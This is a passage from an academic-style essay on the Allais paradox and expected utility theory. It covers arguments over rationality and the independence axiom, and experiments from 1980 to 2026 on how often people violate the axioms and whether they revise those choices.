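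Allais's opponents largely conceded his first point, that real people do not follow expected utility. Paul Samuelson, one of the theory's strongest defenders at the Paris conference, had already given up its empirical validity and defended only its normative interest. Allais then argued that deriving the theory from axioms does not settle whether a rational person should follow it, because the same question applies to the axioms. Under his own, much less demanding abstract definition, a rational person ranks options consistently, uses objective probabilities where they are available, and respects dominance. Respecting dominance means preferring one lottery to another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of prize and a better chance of reaching some level. Someone who chooses A and D can meet all of these requirements.

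A defender of expected utility could object that Allais had chosen a definition of rationality that suited him. Mongin thinks Allais added his "experimental definition of rationality", which means finding out how rational people actually choose, to answer this objection. This risks circularity, since each side could count as rational only the people who agree with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allais therefore required that people be judged rational without reference to their choices under risk. In practice he relied on reputation and education, and sent his questions mainly to decision theorists and to students at an elite engineering school, which is not a convincing test.

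Mongin finds a better test in Allais's remarks. As he reads them, rational people try to make their particular choices follow general rules they are prepared to defend. MacCrimmon and Larsson measured something close to this, and Mongin proposes completing their design with another round of choices, using new problems. People would count as rational only if their final choices agreed with the rules they had endorsed, but they could change their minds along the way. The new problems matter because someone who repeats an earlier answer may be stubborn or inattentive rather than consistent.

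This would improve on averages. But a person could pass the test by faithfully following a foolish rule, such as always taking the lottery with the largest prize, however unlikely. The test can identify people who are consistent by their own standards, but it can't show whether those standards are good, which is what Allais and Savage disagreed about.

### Common errors

The usual reply to Allais is that a choice can be a mistake even if most people make it, just as a wrong answer to a long multiplication is still wrong if most people get it. Savage considered his own original choices to be mistakes of this kind.

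The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tries to answer this reply with Condorcet's jury theorem. If each member of a group is more likely to be right than wrong on a yes-or-no question, and they judge independently, then the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. With 19 people who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 81% of the time. But if each person is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 19% of the time. People who call the Allais choices a common error are claiming that each person is more likely to be wrong than right about them, and counting votes cannot refute that claim. The encyclopedia adds that choosing against independence may count as a vote against it, but that choosing in line with it is hardly a vote for it. The ten students who obeyed the theory but preferred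 the certainty rule are an example.

The comparison with arithmetic has a weakness, however. We can check a multiplication by another method, and people who see the check accept it. According to the encyclopedia, MacCrimmon's executives later corrected their violations of some principles, notably transitivity (if you prefer X to Y and Y to Z, you prefer X to Z) and dominance, but were substantially more resistant to changing their Allais and Ellsberg choices. So they were willing to admit mistakes, but less willing to regard these choices as mistakes. This does not prove that they were right, since some errors are harder to see than others. But anyone who calls the choices an error needs to explain what is wrong with them beyond the fact that they violate the axiom.

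Malmnäs accuses Savage of failing to do this, and of arguing for the sure-thing principle by assuming it. That seems too harsh if, as Dietrich and colleagues think, Savage was reporting a changed preference. But if someone looks at the same table of tickets and still prefers A and D, Savage's change of preference gives them no reason to accept the principle.

### A choice in two steps

Some defenders of expected utility have tried to supply the missing argument by spreading the choice over time. Suppose there is an 89% chance that you get nothing and the game ends, and an 11% chance that you reach a choice between $1 million for sure and lottery L from Allais's problem (a 10/11 chance of $5 million).

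If you plan to take the $1 million, your overall chance of getting it is 11%, which is option C in Allais's problem. If you plan to take L, your overall chance of $5 million is 0.11 × 10/11, or 10%, which is option D. Someone who makes the Allais choices prefers D to C and so plans to take L. But on reaching the choice, they prefer the sure $1 million to L, for much the same reason they preferred A to B. They abandon the plan, although nothing unexpected has happened.

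This can cost money. Suppose the person starts with C and pays $100 to exchange it for D. If the game reaches the choice, the person holds L and pays another $100 to exchange it for the sure $1 million. The person ends up with either no prize and $100 in fees, or $1 million and $200 in fees. C would have given the same prizes without the fees. Someone who foresees this can refuse the first exchange, but then keeps C while preferring D.

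The argument so far infers that someone who prefers A to B also prefers $1 million to L, but that inference uses independence, which this person does not accept. The person might prefer A to B and still take L over a sure $1 million. They would then break their plan in a changed game, where the 89% chance brings $1 million instead of nothing. In that game, planning to take the sure $1 million amounts to choosing A, and planning to take L amounts to choosing B. Because the person prefers A, they plan to take the $1 million, but when they reach the choice, they take L. So a strict preference between $1 million and L, in either direction, leads to a broken plan in one of the two games.

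Samuelson presented what Mongin believes may be the first argument of this kind at the Paris conference in 1952, and Allais dismissed it as irrelevant. In 1989, Machina answered the modern version by rejecting its assumption that people who reach a choice should consider only what can still happen. On his view, someone who has come through an 89% chance of getting nothing has borne that risk and may let it count, even though the bad outcome did not occur. Similarly, what you had for lunch can affect what you want for dinner. The person who reaches the choice therefore still sees the two options as parts of C and D and still prefers D. They take the gamble as planned and never pay the second $100.

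The reply fits Machina's point about the coin toss used to defend independence, that what people want if the coin lands heads may well depend on what they would have got from tails. Allais had suggested something similar, that the chances in a lottery can complement one another, so that people value an 11% chance of $1 million differently depending on whether the other 89% also brings $1 million or brings nothing.

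But lunch really happened and leaves you less hungry, while a bad outcome that did not occur leaves nothing behind except perhaps relief. Two people with the same tastes and wealth might each be offered $1 million or L, one after coming through the 89% chance of nothing and the other without having faced it. Their possible futures are the same, yet on Machina's view one may have good reason to gamble and the other to take the money. He also has to explain which past risks count, since most people have survived many, and it would be odd if a dangerous drive ten years ago affected the choice.

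One could instead count the relief, or the disappointment of losing after turning down a sure million, as part of the outcome. Winning nothing with B would then be worse than winning nothing with D, and the Allais choices would no longer contradict expected utility. But if we may redescribe outcomes whenever a choice seems to break the rules, hardly any choice will break them.

These objections make Machina's position less attractive, but they do not show that it is incoherent. A person who follows it carries out every plan and does not lose money through the exchanges above. A defender of expected utility can still insist that only what remains possible should matter, but someone who doubts that a shared outcome is irrelevant before the draw has little reason to agree that it becomes irrelevant afterwards.

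## Later tests of the frequency and stability of violations, 1980 to 2026

Results from nineteen students could not show how often people in general violate the axioms, and the students had no chance to reconsider their choices. Later researchers used much larger samples to study first how often violations occur, and then whether they persist when people reconsider.

### Pooled data on the two problems

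In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) re-examined the original choices from 39 articles, including the 1979 chapter. These articles contain 143 versions of the common-ratio problem and 14,909 observations. They had already done this for the common-consequence problem, with 81 versions and 8,947 observations.

| Problem | Versions | Usual effect | No effect | Reverse effect |
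|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common ratio | 143 | 85 (59%) | 43 (30%) | 15 (10%) |
| Common consequence | 81 | 38 (47%) | 27 (33%) | 16 (20%) |

In the usual violation, people choose the safer option in the first problem and the riskier one in the second; in the reverse violation, they do the opposite. An "effect" here means that one kind of violation outnumbers the other. If 20 people in 100 make the usual violation and 20 make the reverse one, there is no effect, although 40 people have violated the theory. The table therefore shows which kind of violation is more common, but not what share of people violate the theory.

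MacCrimmon and Larsson called the common-ratio problem "more of a 'paradox' (if either is)" than Allais's famous common-consequence problem, because it produced more violations. The pooled data support them. One in five versions of the common-consequence problem produced the opposite of the effect Allais predicted.

Experimental design explains some of this variation. Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that, in the common-ratio problem, lowering the ratio from the median of 0.25 to the 0.01 in Allais's own example raises the chance of the usual violation by about 13 percentage points. The violation is also more common when the smaller prize is close to the larger one. Describing the options as plain probabilities, rather than as lotteries whose prizes are further lotteries, adds about 21 points.

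The effect of the size of the stakes is less certain. With imaginary prizes, the estimates imply that raising the top prize from $100 to $1 million adds about ten points. With real prizes, larger amounts seem to make the usual violation rarer, but this effect is not statistically significant once the analysis allows for similarities among studies from the same country. MacCrimmon and Larsson found that only the relative size of the prizes mattered. The later data confirm that relative size matters but suggest that absolute size also has some influence, at least when the prizes are imaginary.

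Blavatskyy and colleagues left out common-ratio experiments that had no certain option, so their data cannot be used to test the 1979 finding that violations still occur without one.

Researchers have also often reused the same few probabilities. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, found that 34 of the 81 common-consequence experiments used Allais's probabilities. In those 34, usual violations outnumbered reverse ones by 17 percentage points on average. In the other 47, reverse violations led by 3 points, which is close to no effect. The common-ratio effect persisted more strongly at other probabilities, where usual violations led by 19 points on average, compared with 30 points at Kahneman and Tversky's probabilities.

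### How random errors can imitate a violation

The economist Graham Loomes argued in 2005 that random errors could produce some of the common-ratio results, because people are more likely to make errors when two options are close in value. So even a clear effect need not mean that anyone's preferences conflict with expected utility.

A person who follows expected utility theory might have u(3,000) = 0.9 and u(4,000) = 1. For this person, a sure $3,000 is worth 0.9 and an 80% chance of $4,000 is worth 0.8, a gap of 0.1. If both chances are divided by four, the options are worth 0.225 and 0.2. The gap shrinks to 0.025, so the person is more likely to pick the lower-valued option by accident.

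Suppose the person errs 10% of the time in the first choice and 30% in the second. The usual violation requires a correct first choice and a mistaken second one, which happens with probability

0.9 × 0.3 = 27%.

The reverse violation requires a mistake followed by a correct choice:

0.1 × 0.7 = 7%.

An experimenter who tested many such people would report a strong common-ratio effect, although all of them have expected utility preferences. If the larger prize were attractive enough for them to prefer it both times, the same error rates would produce 27% violations in the reverse direction and 7% in the usual direction. The experimenter's choice of prizes can therefore determine which effect appears.

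Errors can even reverse a majority. Suppose 60 people in 100 slightly prefer the smaller prize, 40 strongly prefer the larger one, and everyone chooses correctly in the first problem. If 30% of the 60 and 10% of the 40 make a mistake in the second problem, only 42 + 4 = 46 people choose the smaller prize there.

This weakens one reason for thinking that the 12 clearly inconsistent students in 1979 really disagreed with the theory. The reason was that careless slips would follow no pattern, but they can if one choice is harder than the other. We do not know how often those students slipped, so errors may explain some of their violations, but we cannot assume that they explain all of them.

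### Asking for amounts instead of choices

In a 2024 paper, McGranaghan and colleagues avoided this bias by asking people for amounts. For example, a person might state the prize h that would make an 80% chance of h exactly as good as $3,000 for sure, and then the h that would make a 20% chance of h as good as a 25% chance of $3,000. Under expected utility both answers satisfy

u(3,000) = 0.8 u(h),

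so they should be the same. Someone who especially values certainty will ask for a larger h in the first question. Errors make individual answers too high or too low, but if they average zero, they do not bias the difference between the two average answers.

The method also deals with the problem of critical values that MacCrimmon and Larsson had found. Each person's answer is their own critical value, so the experimenter does not have to guess which prizes will make the options close enough to reveal a violation.

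With this method, McGranaghan and colleagues found no systematic common-ratio effect. The effect's size and even its direction depended on the numbers in the problem, especially the common ratio. They also confirmed that errors affect the second choice more than the first.

A violation can also be common but small. Chambers and Echenique's *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2026) uses a version of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's alternative to expected utility, with parameters other researchers had estimated from people's choices. A person who fits this model makes the usual violation in the problem with $3,000 and $4,000, but raising the 25% chance of $3,000 to 27% is enough to make the second choice agree with the first.

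Chambers and Echenique also prove a general result about a lottery's value, defined as the chance of getting the best prize rather than the worst that the person finds equally good. Under expected utility, the value of a mixture is the weighted average of the values of its parts. If a person's values for mixtures are always within ε of that average, some expected utility function matches the person's value for any lottery with n possible outcomes to within (n − 1)ε. The two-point adjustment works for the four lotteries above, but an ε of 0.02 is too small to cover all lotteries, because the same model departs from expected utility by up to about 0.1 for lotteries with a single prize.

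### A reversed common-consequence effect

For their 2026 experiment, McGranaghan and colleagues recruited 2,102 participants online, choosing people who resembled the students in earlier studies. They combined four values (0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9) of q, the chance of the larger prize in the first gamble, with five common ratios (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8). Each participant saw four of the 20 combinations, stated 20 amounts and then made 24 ordinary choices. One participant in five received a bonus based on a randomly selected decision.

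Three questions are enough to test both effects. With q = 0.5 and a common ratio of 0.2, the average answers were as follows.

| Fixed option | Option to match it | Average h |
|---|---|---|
| $15 for sure | 50% chance of h | $38 |
| $15 for sure | 10% chance of h, 80% chance of $15 | $29 |
| 20% chance of $15 | 10% chance of h | $33 |

Expected utility requires the same h in all three rows, because each reduces to u(15) = 0.5 u(h). The first and third rows form a common-ratio problem. People wanted $38 to give up the sure $15 but only $33 when both chances were small, which is the usual effect. The second and third rows form a common-consequence problem, in which both options share an 80% chance of $15 in the second row and of nothing in the third. Under Allais's pattern, the second answer would be higher than the third, but it was $4 lower.

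Both usual effects appeared near the classic values, where q was 0.8 or 0.9 and the common ratio was at most 0.3. The common-ratio effect weakened as the ratio rose and disappeared at 0.5 and 0.8. The common-consequence effect hardly depended on the ratio, but it reversed when q was low. McGranaghan and colleagues found the same results in the ordinary choices, whose prizes they had selected so that errors in opposite directions would roughly cancel.

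These results confirm the 1979 finding that violations depend heavily on the numbers, and that the common-ratio effect is more dependable than the common-consequence effect. MacCrimmon and Larsson found that violations became rarer away from the critical values, but here common-consequence violations changed direction. The reversal also counts against Machina's hypothesis that people become more averse to risk as the lottery they start from gets better. In the table, participants accepted more risk when they would otherwise probably get $15 than when they would probably get nothing.

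McGranaghan and colleagues tentatively suggest that people weigh their chance of winning something against how good the winnings would be. The mixed option in the second row gives a 90% chance of winning something, compared with 50% in the first row, and still offers a chance at a larger prize. None of the leading alternatives to expected utility that they examined, including prospect theory, predicts this combination of effects.

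Answers varied a lot around the averages. Only 21% of the sets of answers showed both usual effects, and even near the classic values only 29% did. Some of this variety is noise, since real differences in preference accounted for only about 31% of the variation in the measures of the two effects. The experiment is strong evidence that Allais's pattern is not general, but it does not show what people would do with a million dollars, because the sure amounts were only between $9 and $27.

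### Showing people their own violations

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked 110 people, mostly students, which general rules they wanted their choices to follow. The rules included independence, transitivity and four other axioms, explained with pictures of coloured circles. If subjects selected a rule, the experimenters used it to make a choice for them that might determine their pay. The subjects then chose among lotteries. Finally, in a step that MacCrimmon and Larsson had left out, they saw each case in which their choices broke a rule they had selected, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

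Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered subjects the opposite of each axiom, to find out whether they were just agreeing with whatever they read. Under the opposite of independence, for instance, someone who prefers lottery A to lottery B should choose the mixture containing B. In the laboratory, 83% of subjects selected independence and 14% selected its opposite. Of those who selected independence, 75% later violated it at least once. Across all six axioms, people who selected an axiom were no more likely to obey it than people who did not, which fits the 1979 finding that people's choices often conflict with their opinions about rules.

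Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online version with 500 people, which concentrated on independence. The table shows what people did about their violations.

| Selected rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Its opposite, laboratory | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
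| Its opposite, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

(In the remaining cases, people did both or made changes that left a conflict.)

Across all six axioms in the laboratory, subjects changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases and dropped the axiom in only 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the subjects' own standards. This conclusion is weaker for independence, where subjects corrected only about a third of their violations. They may have left some conflicts unresolved because they were tired, since they were somewhat less willing to revise late in the session, though this difference could be due to chance.

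The online results also make the corrections hard to interpret. People changed their choices to satisfy the opposite of independence as often as to satisfy independence itself. Someone who revises a choice to fit such a senseless rule has probably not discovered an error. They may be deferring to the rule on the screen, even though Nielsen and Rehbeck worded the instructions neutrally and let people revise in either direction. However, people who selected the senseless rule tended to understand the instructions less well, so the two groups are not fully comparable.

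Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one axiom at a time. They found that subjects revised more readily towards an axiom than towards its opposite for only two axioms, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The latter says that an option you choose from three should still be your choice when one of the others is removed. They found no such difference for independence, either in the laboratory or online. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the original results for irrelevant alternatives, with smaller effects. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of axioms that involve mixing lotteries. If so, not revising a choice that violates such an axiom is weak evidence that someone rejects it.

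More reflective people dropped the independence axiom more often. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave the online participants a test of reflection, with questions whose obvious answers are wrong. Those with above-average scores dropped the axiom in 30% of cases, compared with 17% for those with below-average scores. They changed their lotteries less often, in 27% of cases compared with 36%. This is only a correlation, but it fits badly with the idea that careful thought leads people to accept the axiom.

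Nielsen and Rehbeck did not offer a certainty rule, so their finding that 83% selected independence does not necessarily conflict with the 1979 finding that students on average preferred the certainty rule to independence. Many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects might also have preferred a certainty rule to independence, while still preferring independence to its opposite.

### Arguments and second thoughts

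Humphrey and Kruse (2024), in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, used Slovic and Tversky's approach with 147 subjects and real payments for Allais-type choices. Violations persisted even after subjects had read Savage's argument for the axiom. Wanting to please the experimenter should have moved these subjects towards the axiom, so it cannot explain why they kept their choices, though wanting to appear consistent might.

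Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball got a different result in a survey about retirement savings. As Nielsen and Rehbeck describe it, respondents made decisions in several formats that should lead to the same choice under the axioms. The researchers then explained any inconsistencies without presenting an axiom. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) report in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that when people saw the simple and compound versions side by side, they revised, on average, towards what independence requires. Explaining an inconsistency puts less pressure on people than recommending a rule does, but it still suggests that their answers ought to agree.

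Herweg and colleagues also review experiments in which people repeated or revised their choices without being given arguments for either side. Their choices tended to become more consistent with expected utility, which suggests that at least some violations are slips.

Herweg and colleagues designed an experiment to remove two possible biases in Nielsen and Rehbeck's design. The senseless rules may have made the axioms look better by comparison. Also, only people who had selected an axiom could reconsider their violations of it, so the results left out anyone who rejected independence and broke it on purpose. Herweg and colleagues dropped the senseless rules, called the axioms "choice assistants", and let everyone review all their choices, including those that obeyed the axioms.

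They tested four axioms but not independence itself. The closest was branch independence, the condition on shared outcomes that the Allais choices violate. Only 40% of the 237 subjects in the main analysis selected it at first, compared with 82% in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory. The gap suggests that support for an axiom depends partly on how researchers present it.

Herweg and colleagues could clearly classify 240 cases across the four axioms. They counted 167 as intentional violations, because the subject kept violating the axiom and finally declined to endorse it, and 73 as mistakes, because the subject ended up both endorsing and obeying it. Intentional violations also outnumbered mistakes for branch independence alone. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory, by contrast, subjects had corrected 12 of their 22 violations of that axiom.

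Some of the violations classed as "intentional" may not be deliberate. The category would include anyone who never selected the axiom and then clicked through the review without changing anything, even out of boredom. This method may therefore count inattentive people as rejecting an axiom, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck's tends to miss people who do reject one. The true share of deliberate violations could be well below 70%, but it is unlikely to be negligible, since violations also persisted when Humphrey and Kruse argued against them directly.

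### Ellsberg choices

All of these experiments on reconsideration used known probabilities, so they did not test whether people would stand by their choices in Ellsberg's problem. But Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, report that later experimenters have confirmed the usual pattern of choices in that problem.

They also describe Ellsberg's second problem, which has two urns of 100 balls each. One contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other contains red and black balls in an unknown proportion. People typically do not care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the urn with the known proportion. If they prefer it whether they are betting on red or black, they must assign each colour a probability below 1/2 in the unknown urn. The two probabilities then add up to less than 1, although every ball is red or black.

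The early studies by MacCrimmon and by Slovic and Tversky included Ellsberg's problem, but these later experiments on reconsideration did not.
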